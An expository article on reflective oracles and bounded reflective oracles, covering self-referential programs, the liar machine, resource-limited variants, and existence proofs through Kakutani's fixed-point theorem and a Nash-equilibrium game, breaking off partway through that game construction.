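# Bounded reflective oracles and their use in defining self-referential predictors and agents

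## Programs that predict themselves, and the reflective oracle

A reflective oracle is an idealised device that correctly answers questions about the output of randomised programs, including programs that query the oracle itself while they run. A bounded reflective oracle needs to be correct only for programs that stay within a fixed limit on resources such as running time, and that query the oracle only about other programs within that limit. Researchers use both to define objects that refer to themselves, such as a market forecast that depends on trades which in turn depend on the forecast, or an agent that has to predict a world in which other agents are predicting it. Without such a device, these definitions tend to lead to a contradiction or a computation that never stops. Much of the early work came in 2014 and 2015 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research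 organisation in Berkeley, California, and it draws on game theory nearly as much as on the theory of computation.

### Machines, coins and oracles

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer program. It consists of a finite table of rules for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape. Some machines halt and leave an output, while others run forever, and no Turing machine can decide for every machine whether it will halt. The model sets no limit on time or memory, so if a task is proven impossible for Turing machines, a faster computer would not make it possible.

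A probabilistic Turing machine can also flip coins, so it may output 1 on one run and 0 on the next. We therefore describe its behavior by the probability of each output. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015), which gave the subject its present form, allows a coin to come up heads with any rational probability. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) allows only fair coins, which makes no difference unless we count the machine's steps.

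An oracle, in the sense Alan Turing introduced in the 1930s, is a black box that a machine can consult. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes the mechanism. The machine writes its question on a separate tape and enters a special state, and its next move depends on the answer. The answer need not be computable. An oracle's specification lists the questions it accepts and what counts as a right answer to each, but leaves open how the answers could be produced, a point the lecture slides *Oracle modalities* (2026) also stress. The best-known example is the halting oracle, which answers whether any given ordinary Turing machine ever halts.

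Finally, a program needs access to its own source code. It can get this by storing a template of itself with a gap in it, together with an instruction to fill the gap with a copy of the template. Following the instruction produces the program's full text, including the instruction. The program therefore does not have to contain a complete copy of itself, which would make it longer than itself. Programmers call this quining, and the general result behind it is Kleene's second recursion theorem. The theorem allows definitions such as "M is the machine that computes something about M", and also lets two programs have access to each other's text.

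### Why a program cannot predict a world that contains it

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano's opening example is the game of Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second player wins if they differ. Suppose that both players are deterministic Turing machines with unlimited computing power and that each has the other's source code.

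If two players' programs predict each other in the obvious way, by running each other, neither ever reaches a choice. The first player's program begins by running the second player's, which begins by running the first player's, and so on. Unlimited computing power does not help, because the computation has no last step.

A method that predicts the opponent without running it would also fail, because the two machines' predictions cannot both be correct. Both machines are deterministic, so each plays either heads or tails. Suppose the first plays heads. The second predicts this and plays tails. The first predicts that and also plays tails, which contradicts the assumption. Assuming that the first plays tails leads to the same contradiction. Fallenstein and colleagues quote the economist Ken Binmore as saying that a universal Turing machine can predict its opponents' behaviour, but cannot do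 so perfectly while taking part in the game.

A single program is enough to produce the contradiction. Suppose a predictor program could take the source code of any program and always return the bit that program will output. Then we could write a liar program that obtains its own source code, runs the predictor on it, and outputs the opposite bit, which makes the prediction wrong. The argument assumes only that the predictor always returns something and that the liar can run it. Simulation doesn't meet the first assumption because it sometimes returns nothing.

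We can drop the second assumption by giving the predictor a halting oracle, so that the liar can no longer run the predictor. The predictor can then check whether a program halts and run it only if it does, which lets it predict every ordinary program. But any world that contains this predictor contains an oracle machine, and a halting oracle only answers questions about ordinary machines. The oracle cannot be extended to cover the machines that use it. If it could, there would be a machine that queries the oracle about whether the machine itself will run forever, and runs forever exactly when the answer is no, so either answer would be wrong.

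A stronger oracle can cover the machines with a halting oracle, but it does not cover the machines that use the stronger oracle itself. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, describes the same problem for ideal predictors. A stronger oracle makes the best predictor for a given class of hypotheses computable, but it also enlarges the class, and the best predictor for the enlarged class is uncomputable even with that oracle. The predictor therefore always has to be more powerful than what it predicts, and a predictor that is part of the world it predicts cannot meet this requirement. Solomonoff induction, the standard ideal of prediction, assumes a predictor outside the world. It considers all computable hypotheses and favours those with short programs. As jessicata (2015; the forum handle of Jessica Taylor) points out in *Forum Digest*, an environment that contains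 a Solomonoff inductor is uncomputable, and the inductor loses any guarantee of accuracy in it.

*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) considers a weaker oracle, which returns the output of any program that halts and an arbitrary bit for any program that runs forever. This oracle does not decide halting, so a machine that defies predictions about whether it halts does not contradict it. The liar program still contradicts it, by querying the oracle about its own output, returning the opposite bit and halting. Because the liar always halts, the oracle has to predict its output correctly, but the output is always the opposite of the prediction. The contradiction therefore comes from requiring a definite bit in answer to every question about a program that halts, not from programs that run forever.

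### The definition of a reflective oracle

Game theorists have long dealt with this problem by letting players choose at random, which they call using a mixed strategy. In Matching Pennies, no pair of definite choices is stable, because one player would always do better to switch. But if each player flips a fair coin, neither can gain by doing anything else. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano apply this idea to the oracle. It takes questions about probabilities and may answer some of them at random.

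The machines in question are probabilistic oracle machines: programs that can flip coins and put questions to an oracle O during their run. A query is a pair (M, p), where M is a probabilistic oracle machine and the threshold p is a rational number between 0 and 1. It asks whether M outputs 1 with probability above p. For the moment M must be a machine that, run with O, halts with probability 1 and outputs either 0 or 1. (The definition extends to machines that may never halt, which matters for learning agents.) Write P(M = 1) for the probability that M outputs 1 when run with O, and O(M, p) for the oracle's answer. The oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every query:

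- if P(M = 1) > p, then O(M, p) = 1 with certainty;
- if P(M = 1) < p, then O(M, p) = 0 with certainty.

When P(M = 1) is exactly p, neither condition applies, and the oracle may answer 1 with any probability from 0 to 1. Fallenstein and colleagues take the answer 1 to mean that P(M = 1) is at least p, and the answer 0 to mean that it is at most p. Both statements are true at equality, so the oracle can choose between them at random without giving a false answer.

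Repeated calls to the oracle are independent. If a machine makes the same query twice and the answer is random, the second answer does not depend on the first. An oracle's behaviour is therefore fully described by the probability, for each query, that the answer is 1. Kusum's recent restatement keeps the independence rule, with fresh randomness at each call.

This definition is circular in a way that the definition of a halting oracle is not. Whether an ordinary machine halts does not depend on an oracle, but whether M outputs 1 with probability above p may, because M may consult the oracle, even about M itself. The oracle's answers therefore help determine how the machines behave, and the machines' behaviour determines which answers are correct. The two conditions test whether a given list of answer probabilities is consistent, but they do not provide a way to work out the answers. A list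 that passes is a fixed point, meaning that its answers remain correct when the machines run with them. Fallenstein and colleagues prove the non-obvious result that some list passes for all queries at once.

### The liar machine at threshold 1/2

The obvious place to test the definition is the program that ruined every earlier attempt. In the new setting the liar is the machine

M = 1 − O(M, 1/2).

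It obtains its own source code, asks whether it outputs 1 with probability above one half, and outputs the opposite of the answer.

Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to this query. The machine outputs 1 exactly when the oracle answers 0, so P(M = 1) = 1 − x. If x < 1/2, then P(M = 1) is above the threshold, so the oracle must answer 1 with certainty. That makes x = 1, a contradiction. If x > 1/2, then P(M = 1) is below the threshold, so the oracle must answer 0 with certainty. That makes x = 0, also a contradiction. So x must be 1/2. P(M = 1) then equals the threshold, so neither condition applies and the oracle may answer 1 half the time. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano give 1/2 as a value that works, and Leike and colleagues add that every reflective oracle must have it.

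On every run, the oracle's answer is the opposite of the liar program M's output, so when the answer is 1, M outputs 0. Both answers are still true in the sense given above, because the query is about the probability that M outputs 1, which is one half, rather than the outcome of a single run. At every other threshold, the oracle's answer is fixed. Any program that queries the oracle about whether M outputs 1 with probability above 0.49 always gets the answer 1, and at 0.51 it always gets 0. The oracle does not correctly forecast the bit M outputs on a given run, which the liar program shows is impossible for any predictor.

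The probability that the oracle answers 1 depends on the threshold. If the threshold is 1/3, so that the machine is 1 − O(M, 1/3), the same reasoning forces the oracle to answer 1 with probability 2/3. The machine then outputs 1 with probability 1/3, which again equals the threshold.

A variant shows why it matters that repeated calls are independent. Let M′ query the oracle on (M′, 1/2) twice and output 0 only if both answers are 1. If each answer is 1 with probability x, both are 1 with probability x², so P(M′ = 1) = 1 − x². Consistency requires x² = 1/2, so x = √(1/2), or about 0.707. If the oracle repeated its first answer instead, x would have to be 1/2, as with the ordinary liar. A reflective oracle's answer probabilities can therefore be irrational even when the program flips no coins of its own and the threshold is rational.

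The definition does not always force a single value. The machine N = O(N, 1/2) outputs whatever the oracle answers about it, so P(N = 1) = x. If x is 1 or 0, the machine always outputs that value and the oracle's answer is correct. The value 1/2 is also allowed, since it puts the machine exactly at the threshold. There are therefore many reflective oracles, which answer some queries differently, and the two conditions do not single out one of them. This will matter for agents, whose choices can depend on which oracle they share.

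### From truth predicates to oracle machines

The idea began in mathematical logic, with *Topological truth predicates* (Benya_Fallenstein, 2014), a November 2014 forum post by the first author of the later paper. A truth predicate is a formula that picks out the true sentences of a language. Alfred Tarski proved that no sufficiently rich language can contain its own truth predicate, because a sentence could then assert its own falsehood, as in the liar paradox. As a substitute, the post proposed a function of two sentences, φ and ψ, that cannot both be true. The function takes the value 0 if φ is true and 1 if ψ is true, and it may take any value between 0 and 1 if neither is.

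The sentences may mention the function itself, but they must satisfy a condition from topology. Roughly, a true sentence must stay true when finitely many values of the function change by a small enough amount. A strict inequality meets this condition, since a quantity above one half stays above it after a small enough change, but the statement that a quantity equals exactly one half does not. Taking φ to be "the probability is below p" and ψ to be "the probability is above p" gives essentially the two conditions on a reflective oracle, and neither sentence is true when the probability equals p.

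Paul Christiano replied in a comment that few readers would be able to follow the idea in this form, and that a version for computer scientists already existed. He had discussed it with Scott Aaronson in March 2013 and worked it out with Jessica Taylor that April, after a MIRI workshop. His oracle takes a probabilistic oracle machine and a number n, and returns a possibly random estimate of the probability that the machine outputs 1, accurate to within 1/n. Fallenstein kept the machines but replaced the estimate with a yes-or-no question about whether that probability exceeds a threshold. According to jessicata's digest of 22 March 2015, this oracle always returned 0 for a program that did not halt under every possible oracle. Fallenstein's later post *Multibit reflective oracles* dropped that rule and also allowed questions about programs that output a stream of bits, though questions about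 single bits later proved to be enough.

MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* (2015) announced the resulting papers on 28 April. The form of the definition has changed little since then. Leike and colleagues, and Kusum a decade later, use a three-part query, whose third part is an input for the machine, and also cover machines that may not halt. For a machine that takes no input and always outputs a bit, their conditions reduce to the same two as before.

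### An oracle without a time limit

The definition sets no limit on how long M runs. The oracle answers a query about M in one step, whether M halts after ten steps or after more steps than there are atoms in the universe. This assumes a great deal of power, although the freedom to randomise at equality removes some of it, and Leike and colleagues prove that reflective oracles cannot serve as halting oracles. They also show that no program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. At best, a reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge probabilistically to the right answer, though one never knows how close they are. This may be acceptable for a theory of perfect reasoners, but it is much less so for defining a predictor that could in principle be run. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor ended their talk on the subject by remarking that the real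 world contains no reflective oracles.

The forum post *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* proposes requiring the oracle to answer correctly only about machines that run for a sufficiently short time and have access to the same oracle. An ordinary program can then, in principle, compute the oracle outright. The oracle must still answer correctly about the liar machine, which is very short. *Bounded Oracle Induction*, which the pseudonymous writer Diffractor posted in 2018, builds a self-referential market forecast on such a bounded oracle. Limiting each machine's running time separately is not enough, because a machine that has run out of time can hand the rest of its work to another machine by asking the oracle what that machine would output.

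## The definition of a bounded reflective oracle

Diffractor's 2018 definition keeps the query of the unbounded oracle, a pair (A, p) of a probabilistic oracle machine and a threshold, and adds a limit on running time. The oracle has to be right about A only if A meets two requirements:

- A runs within a fixed time bound;
- A queries the oracle only about machines with the same time bound.

For such a machine, the oracle must meet the two conditions for a reflective oracle. The oracle may answer 1 with any probability when P(A = 1) is exactly p or when A exceeds the time bound.

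Only the freedom for slow machines is new, and it permits false answers. Suppose the bound is 1,000 steps, and A counts to a million and then outputs 1. P(A = 1) is 1, but the oracle may answer 0 at every threshold. It may also answer 0 at threshold 0.2 and 1 at threshold 0.8, which no probability could fit. The unbounded definition, as Kusum states it, is stricter about machines that may run forever, because the answers at all thresholds must fit a single probability. A bounded oracle's false answers look the same as its true ones, so the author of a program that relies on the oracle has to make sure the program never queries the oracle about a slow machine.

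The running time of a machine includes the time spent on its queries. *Oracle Induction Proofs*, the companion to Diffractor's post, counts each query as one step plus the time it takes to write the query down. This does not include the running time of the machine the query is about. If it did, no machine could query the oracle about itself under a time limit. The liar machine, for example, would have to run for longer than itself, whereas under this convention it needs only a few steps.

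### Why a time limit on each machine is not enough

In Diffractor's definition, A and the machines it queries have the same bound. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* explains why it fails to give each machine a limit that depends on its own input. Suppose we want an oracle that is right about all programs that run in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps on input n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A query then consists of a machine T, a number n, a possible output x and a threshold p. To find the right answer, we follow every possible run of T for the permitted number of steps and add up the probabilities of the runs that output x. Runs that use up their steps count as timeouts. The usual two conditions then apply to this total.

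The counterexample is a machine called Em(A), where A is any program that takes no input, however long it runs. Given a number n, Em(A) simulates A for n steps. If A halts in that time, Em(A) outputs A's output. If not, Em(A) queries the oracle about whether Em(A) outputs x on input 2ⁿ, and outputs x if the answer is 1.

Simulating n steps takes on the order of n log n time. Writing 2ⁿ in binary takes on the order of n time, because it is a 1 followed by n zeros. So Em(A) runs in time polynomial in n, and the oracle has to be right about it for every n.

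Now let A be a program that runs for a billion steps and then outputs 1. We ask the oracle whether Em(A), given n = 10, outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. Em(A) uses the same threshold in its own queries.

1. Given 10, Em(A) simulates ten steps of A. A has not finished, so Em(A) queries the oracle about Em(A) with the number 1,024.
2. Given 1,024, Em(A) simulates 1,024 steps. A still has not finished, so Em(A) queries the oracle about Em(A) with the number 2¹⁰²⁴, which has 309 decimal digits.
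3. Given 2¹⁰²⁴, Em(A) has far more steps than it needs. It simulates A to the end and outputs 1.

The result then passes back along the chain. Em(A) outputs 1 when given 2¹⁰²⁴, so the oracle must answer 1 to the query about it. Em(A) therefore outputs 1 when given 1,024, so the oracle must answer 1 to that query too, and Em(A) outputs 1 when given 10. Em(A) thus returns the result of a billion-step computation even though it has time to simulate only ten steps. If A took longer than 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, the next number in the chain would be 2 raised to the power 2¹⁰²⁴. The post's example is the sixth "busy beaver", the program that runs longest among all halting programs with six internal states, and a finite number of calls is enough for that program too.

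Every machine in the chain runs within its own time limit, but the oracle's answers must still reflect the output of every program that halts. No ordinary program could compute such an oracle, so the time limit would not serve its purpose. Suppose a program could compute the oracle's answer probabilities to within 1/3. Then we could write a program A that estimates the oracle's probability of answering 1 about Em(A) given 10, and outputs 0 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Since A halts, the oracle's answer must match A's output with certainty, but A always outputs the opposite of that answer. Leike and colleagues also use a machine that computes the oracle's answer about itself, instead of querying the oracle, to argue that the unbounded oracle is not computable.

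### One bound for the whole chain

*Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* solves this problem by preventing the number from growing. A machine that receives the number n may query the oracle only about machines that receive a number no larger than n. We also choose an increasing function f, which may be linear, polynomial or exponential. If the first machine in a chain receives n, then f(n) bounds the running time and query length of that machine and of every machine it queries, directly or indirectly.

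Em(A) gains nothing under this rule. Given 10, it may query the oracle only with numbers up to 10. If it uses 1,024 anyway, the oracle may return anything. A faster-growing f gives all the machines more time but does not restore the escalation. With f(n) = 2ⁿ, for example, every machine in a chain that starts from 10 has the same 1,024 steps.

Under this rule, a chain can still contain any number of machines. A machine can do part of a computation, write the unfinished state into a query and leave the rest to another machine with the same bound. But the state has to fit into the query, and only finitely many queries are short enough. If queries have at most 100 bits, for example, there are fewer than 2¹⁰¹ of them. A chain that never ends must therefore repeat a query. Its machines then form a finite group that query the oracle about each other, like a larger version of the liar machine, and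 such a group has a fixed point. The length limit also applies to the threshold. A threshold of 2⁻ᵏ takes about k binary digits to write, so the limit restricts how finely a machine can measure a probability.

The post also defines a C-reflective oracle, for a single number C, as one that answers correctly about any machine that halts with probability 1 in at most C steps and "has access to an C-reflective oracle". The machine must use the same oracle that answers the query, because a different one could change the machine's output probabilities. Setting C = f(n) gives the bound for a chain that starts from n.

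### A limit on calls instead of time

Fallenstein and colleagues had already defined a restricted oracle in 2015, for a different purpose. They call an oracle reflective on R, where R is a set of queries, if it meets the two reflection conditions for every query in R. It may answer all other queries in any way. To connect such oracles with finite games, they consider sets R with three properties:

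- R is finite.
- R is closed, meaning that a machine in R never puts a query to the oracle that is not itself in R.
- R is bounded, meaning that some number B limits how many oracle calls any machine in R can make.

The last two properties must hold whatever oracle we connect the machines to, including oracles that are not reflective.

For the liar machine M, the set {(M, 1/2)} has all three properties, with B = 1. The variant M′ from the previous section, which makes its query twice, needs B = 2. If a machine K outputs the oracle's answer to (M, 0.49), the set {(K, 1/2)} is not closed, because it does not contain (M, 0.49). The smallest closed set containing (K, 1/2) also contains (M, 0.49) and (M, 1/2), since M makes the query (M, 1/2). Because R is a set of pairs, it can include M at one threshold and leave it out at another, whereas a bound on running time admits or excludes the whole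 machine.

| Formulation | What the limit applies to | Which queries a machine may make | Under which oracles it must obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffractor | running time | about machines with the same time bound | not specified |
| *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* | running time and query length | about machines within the same limits, along the whole chain | not specified |
| Fallenstein and colleagues | number of oracle calls | members of the same finite set | all |

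"Bounded" therefore has two different meanings. A machine that flips a coin until it lands heads and then outputs 1 halts with probability 1 and makes no oracle calls, so it can belong to a bounded set in the 2015 sense. But its running time has no upper bound, so a C-reflective oracle doesn't have to answer correctly about it, whatever C is.

Conversely, a time limit is enough to satisfy the 2015 properties. In C steps, a machine can make at most C oracle calls and write at most C symbols. If every machine in every chain stays within the limit, their queries form a finite, closed and bounded set.

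The rule for this set is circular, because a machine counts if it is fast enough and queries the oracle only about machines that count. The liar queries the oracle only about itself, so the rule is consistent with either including or excluding it. To settle such cases, we start with a list of every query of at most C symbols whose machine always finishes within C steps. We then remove any query whose machine might make a query that is not on the list, and repeat until there is nothing left to remove. The procedure ends because the list is finite, and it leaves the largest closed set. The liar stays on the list if C is large enough for its code and its running time. If we had instead built the list up from machines that make no queries, we would never have reached the liar, and the oracle would not have to answer self-referential queries correctly.

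### Machines at the edge of the rule

The definitions in the two posts are brief and leave room for disagreement about machines that break the rule only sometimes or only indirectly. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* presents its results as the product of about two hours' work, and a reader commenting below the post asks for clear formal statements of the definitions and theorems.

Suppose a machine flips a fair coin, outputs 1 at once on heads, and on tails runs past the bound before it outputs 0. It outputs 1 with probability 1/2, but a C-reflective oracle may answer anything about it, because the oracle's answers are constrained only for machines that halt within C steps with probability 1. Even a small chance of running over removes the guarantee. A machine can flip at most C coins by step C, so any sequence of fair flips that leads past the bound has a probability of at least 2⁻ᶜ.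 Diffractor's phrase "bounded runtime" most naturally means the same condition, although on its own it could also mean a limit on the average runtime. The four-part query described earlier counts timeouts as a separate outcome, so the total for output 1 is 1/2 and the oracle must answer 1 at threshold 1/4. A programmer who wants this behaviour from the other definitions can build a clock into the machine that stops it shortly before the bound and outputs 0. The machine poses no difficulty for Fallenstein and colleagues, since it always halts and never calls the oracle.

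A harder case is a machine that obeys the bound or breaks it depending on the oracle's answers. Let L query the oracle about (L, 1/2). If the answer is 0, L outputs 1. If the answer is 1, L queries the oracle about some machine that breaks the bound, ignores the reply and outputs 0. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to (L, 1/2), and suppose first that only L's behaviour with the actual oracle matters. If x = 0, L never makes the forbidden query, so the oracle must answer correctly about L. But L then always outputs 1, so the correct answer is 1, which contradicts x = 0. If x > 0, L sometimes makes the forbidden query, so the oracle's answer is unconstrained and x can be any value above 0, up to and including 1.

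If instead L has to obey the rule under every possible oracle, L never counts and x = 0 is permitted too. Neither post specifies which of these it intends, but there are good reasons to require obedience under every oracle. We can then check whether a machine obeys without knowing any of the oracle's answers, by following all its possible runs for C steps. There are at most 2ᶜ of them, because only a coin flip or an oracle answer splits a run in two. The set of permitted oracles is also closed, which matters for existence proofs that take limits. If machines had to obey only under the actual oracle, oracles with x = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on would be permitted, but their limit, with x = 0, would not. The stricter requirement does exclude some harmless machines, such as one that would break the bound only if the oracle wrongly answered that a program which always outputs 1 does not do so with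 probability above one half.

Indirect violations produce the widest disagreement. Let Z be a machine that exceeds the bound. Let Y be a short machine that outputs the oracle's answer about Z, and let X be another that outputs the oracle's answer about Y, with all thresholds at 1/2. The oracle can give any answer about Z, so suppose it always answers 1. Then Y always outputs 1.

- The definition of a C-reflective oracle restricts only a machine's own running time. Y and X are both fast, so the oracle must answer 1 about Y, which makes X output 1, and it must answer 1 about X as well.
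- Diffractor's definition requires a correct answer only about machines that query fast machines. Y queries Z, so the oracle may falsely answer 0 about Y. X queries only Y, which is fast, so the oracle still has to be right about X. Since X now outputs 0, the correct answer is 0.
- Under the chain rule in *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles*, X's chain reaches Z, so neither Y nor X counts and the oracle may answer anything about both.

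The formal definition and the chain rule therefore conflict on Y and X, even though they come from the same post. The post adds that after a violation the oracle can return anything "at that point", which could mean only the answer about Z or the answers about every machine that leads to it. Diffractor's wording also leaves a gap, because Y does not qualify for a correct answer, but the list of cases in which the oracle may randomise includes only machines that exceed the time bound themselves. The natural reading is that the oracle may randomise for Y too.

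With a single fixed bound, the choice hardly affects whether an oracle exists, because a general theorem of Fallenstein and colleagues provides an oracle that is reflective on any set of queries, closed or not. The choice matters when we raise the bound, because under Diffractor's wording the oracle's answer about X can be correct at one bound and wrong at the next. If the new bound is large enough for Z, the oracle has to be right about Z, and its old answer may have been false. Correcting that answer changes what Y outputs, which can change what X outputs.

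This cannot happen with a closed set. Its machines query the oracle only about other members of the set, so if we keep the answers for the whole set, the machines behave as before and the answers remain correct. The same theorem also lets us fix the oracle's answers outside any set we choose. We can therefore keep the old answers and apply the theorem to the queries that the higher bound adds, which gives an oracle that answers both the old and new queries correctly. Applying the limit to the whole chain makes the set closed, which is a reason to prefer it to a limit that applies only one query ahead.

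The market forecast that Diffractor builds needs this kind of growth, because its bound rises from day to day and each day's calculation looks back at earlier forecasts. *Oracle Induction Proofs* sets the bound by the longest-running machine that the oracle has to answer about. Let f(t) be the number of steps that a trader, one of the programs that bet against the forecast, may take on day t, and let l(t) be the number of bits that the forecast covers. A bound of the order of

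l(t)³ + t³l(t)² + f(t)l(t) + f(t) log f(t)

is then enough. The term t³l(t)² comes from adding up a trader's past results, and the others come from calculating the forecast itself. Traders are arbitrary programs, so some of them will run too long or make forbidden queries. The algorithm stops any trader that does either and replaces its bet with one that can neither win nor lose, so the oracle never has to answer about a machine that runs past the bound.

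## Why a bounded reflective oracle exists, and how to compute one

When the resource bound applies to the whole chain of queries, the oracle must answer only finitely many queries correctly. Finding a bounded reflective oracle then means finding one answer probability per query such that together they satisfy the reflection conditions. Game theorists solved a problem of this form around 1950, and Fallenstein and colleagues show how to turn the oracle into a game.

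### From machines to polynomials

Let the queries in the closed set be (M₁, p₁), …, (Mₙ, pₙ), and let xᵢ be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the i-th query. The machines in the set make no other queries, so the oracle can affect them only through x = (x₁, …, xₙ).

The probability that Mᵢ outputs 1 is the sum of the probabilities of its runs that output 1. The probability of a run is a product with one factor for each random event. A coin flip contributes the probability of its result, and an oracle answer to the j-th query contributes xⱼ if the answer is 1 and 1 − xⱼ if it is 0. The sum is therefore a polynomial in x₁, …, xₙ, which we call Pᵢ(x). For example, if a machine flips a fair coin, outputs 1 on heads, and on tails outputs the oracle's answer to the second query, its polynomial is 1/2 + x₂/2. If no machine makes more than B oracle calls, no exponent in these polynomials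 is larger than B.

A time limit also makes every coefficient rational, because there are finitely many runs and every coin has a rational bias. The 2015 definition limits only the number of calls, so a machine may flip coins without limit, and a coefficient can be an infinite sum with an irrational value. The existence proof works either way, because it needs only that the output probabilities vary continuously with the answer probabilities.

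### Fixed points and the answers at equality

A list x determines how the machines behave, and their behaviour determines which answers are correct. Let F(x) be the set of lists of answer probabilities that would be correct for machines running with x. The i-th entry of such a list must be 1 if Pᵢ(x) > pᵢ and 0 if Pᵢ(x) < pᵢ, and it can be any number from 0 to 1 if the two are equal. The oracle described by x is correct exactly when x belongs to F(x), which means that x is a fixed point of F.

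Brouwer's theorem, the best-known result about fixed points, guarantees that a continuous function from a closed, bounded, convex set, such as a cube, to itself maps at least one point to itself. For a function from the interval [0, 1] to itself, the graph starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. Because the function is continuous, its graph must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the output equals the input.

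However, correct answers do not change continuously. For example, the machine M = 1 − O(M, 0.3) outputs 1 with probability 1 − x, where x is the probability that the oracle answers 1. If x is below 0.7, 1 − x is above the threshold of 0.3 and the correct answer is 1. If x is above 0.7, the correct answer is 0. The graph of correct answers drops from 1 to 0 at x = 0.7 and jumps over the diagonal.

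Shizuo Kakutani's theorem of 1941 allows F(x) to be a set of points. It guarantees a fixed point on the same kind of domain if F meets two conditions:

- Every F(x) is non-empty and convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its members.
- The graph of F is closed. If a sequence of lists converges to x, and a choice of one member from each of their sets converges to y, then y belongs to F(x).

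A continuous function is the special case in which every F(x) has a single member, so Kakutani's theorem includes Brouwer's.

F meets both conditions because the oracle can answer 1 with any probability at equality. For M, this freedom adds a vertical line from 0 to 1 at x = 0.7, which crosses the diagonal at height 0.7. So x = 0.7 is a fixed point, and M then outputs 1 with probability 0.3, exactly its threshold. If we allowed only the definite answers 0 and 1 at equality, the graph would be closed, but F(0.7) would contain two separate points and would not be convex. If we instead always required the answer 0 at equality, each F(x) would be convex, but the graph would not be closed, because the correct answer is 1 at every x just below 0.7 and would not be allowed at 0.7 itself. M would have no fixed point under either rule.

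The same reasoning works for any number of queries. F(x) is convex because each entry is either fixed or can take any value in the interval. To show that the graph is closed, consider a sequence of lists converging to x. If Pᵢ(x) > pᵢ, then by continuity the same inequality holds for all lists close enough to x, so their i-th answers are 1 and converge to 1. Similarly, if Pᵢ(x) < pᵢ, the answers converge to 0. If Pᵢ(x) = pᵢ, any limit is allowed.

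We can also use Brouwer's theorem to get a fixed point if we replace the jump with a steep ramp. Let the i-th answer probability be 1/2 + k(Pᵢ(x) − pᵢ), cut off at 0 and 1, with k large. This function is continuous, so it has a fixed point. For M, the fixed point is about 0.682 when k = 10 and 0.698 when k = 100, and it approaches 0.7 as k grows. For a fixed k, the resulting oracle can err only when the output probability is within 1/(2k) of the threshold. We need Kakutani's theorem to remove this margin.

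### Solving small cases

The oracle can randomize its answer only if the machine's output probability equals the threshold. This rule is enough to solve small systems by hand.

| Machines | Probability of output 1 | Correct answer probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| M = 1 − O(M, 0.3) | 1 − x | 0.7 |
| M₁ = O(M₂, 1/2) and M₂ = 1 − O(M₁, 1/2) | x₂ and 1 − x₁ | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| T = O(T, 1/2) | x | 0, 1/2 or 1 |
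| D, which outputs 1 only if two calls on (D, 1/2) both return 0 | (1 − x)² | 1 − 1/√2, about 0.293 |

In the second row, M₁ copies the answer about M₂, and M₂ reverses the answer about M₁. If x₂ > 1/2, then M₁ outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, so x₁ = 1. M₂ then always outputs 0, which requires x₂ = 0, a contradiction. If x₂ < 1/2, then x₁ = 0 and M₂ always outputs 1, which requires x₂ = 1, also a contradiction. So x₂ = 1/2. Since x₂ is strictly between 0 and 1, M₂ must output 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so 1 − x₁ = 1/2 and x₁ = 1/2. The machines are in the same position as the two players in Matching Pennies.

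For D, the two calls are independent, so both return 0 with probability (1 − x)². If x were less than 1 − 1/√2, this probability would exceed 1/2 and x would have to be 1. If x were greater than 1 − 1/√2, the probability would be below 1/2 and x would have to be 0. The only consistent value is x = 1 − 1/√2, which is irrational, like the value for M′ earlier.

Kakutani's theorem guarantees only that at least one solution exists, and T has three. They do not form a convex set. The average of the solutions 0 and 1/2 is 1/4, but at 1/4 T would be below its threshold, so the answer would have to be 0. Ten machines that differ from T only in an irrelevant line of code each have three independent solutions, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 correct ways to answer the ten queries. A machine that outputs the result of a fair coin flip has infinitely many solutions at threshold 1/2, because every answer probability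 is correct.

### A game whose equilibria are oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues' Theorem 5.1 applies to any finite, closed and bounded set of n queries with at most B oracle calls per machine. It uses a game with n(2B + 1) players, each of whom chooses 0 or 1. In any Nash equilibrium, the probabilities with which the first n players choose 1 are the answer probabilities of an oracle that is reflective on the set. John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise, so such an oracle exists.

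The first n players are the main players, one for each query. Main player i receives pᵢ for choosing 0 and should receive Pᵢ(x) on average for choosing 1. In equilibrium, the player chooses the option with the higher expected payoff, which gives the reflection conditions: the player chooses 1 with certainty if Pᵢ(x) > pᵢ, chooses 0 with certainty if Pᵢ(x) < pᵢ, and may use any mixture if the two are equal.

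The main players' choices are not enough to produce this average. Each player makes only one choice per game, so a term such as x² needs a second independent choice with the same probability. Machines that query the oracle about themselves cause another problem. For M = 1 − O(M, 0.3), suppose the main player's reward for choosing 1 depended on that same choice. Choosing 1 would give a reward of 1 − 1 = 0 and choosing 0 would give 0.3, so the player would always choose 0. But x = 0 is the wrong answer about M, because M would then always output 1. The reward therefore has to depend on a choice that stays the same when the player switches its own.

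In the theorem, each main player therefore has B copy players, which must end up choosing 1 with the same probability as the main player. If a term of the polynomial contains xⱼ to the power d, it uses the first d copies of main player j. The term contributes its coefficient if all the copies it uses choose 1, and nothing otherwise. Players randomise independently, so the average contribution equals the term itself.

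To keep a copy player in line, the game pairs it with an auxiliary player in a variant of Matching Pennies. The copy player receives 1 if the two make the same choice. The auxiliary player can receive 1 only if they differ, and only in these two cases:

- the auxiliary player chooses 0, the copy chooses 1 and the main player chooses 0;
- the auxiliary player chooses 1, the copy chooses 0 and the main player chooses 1.

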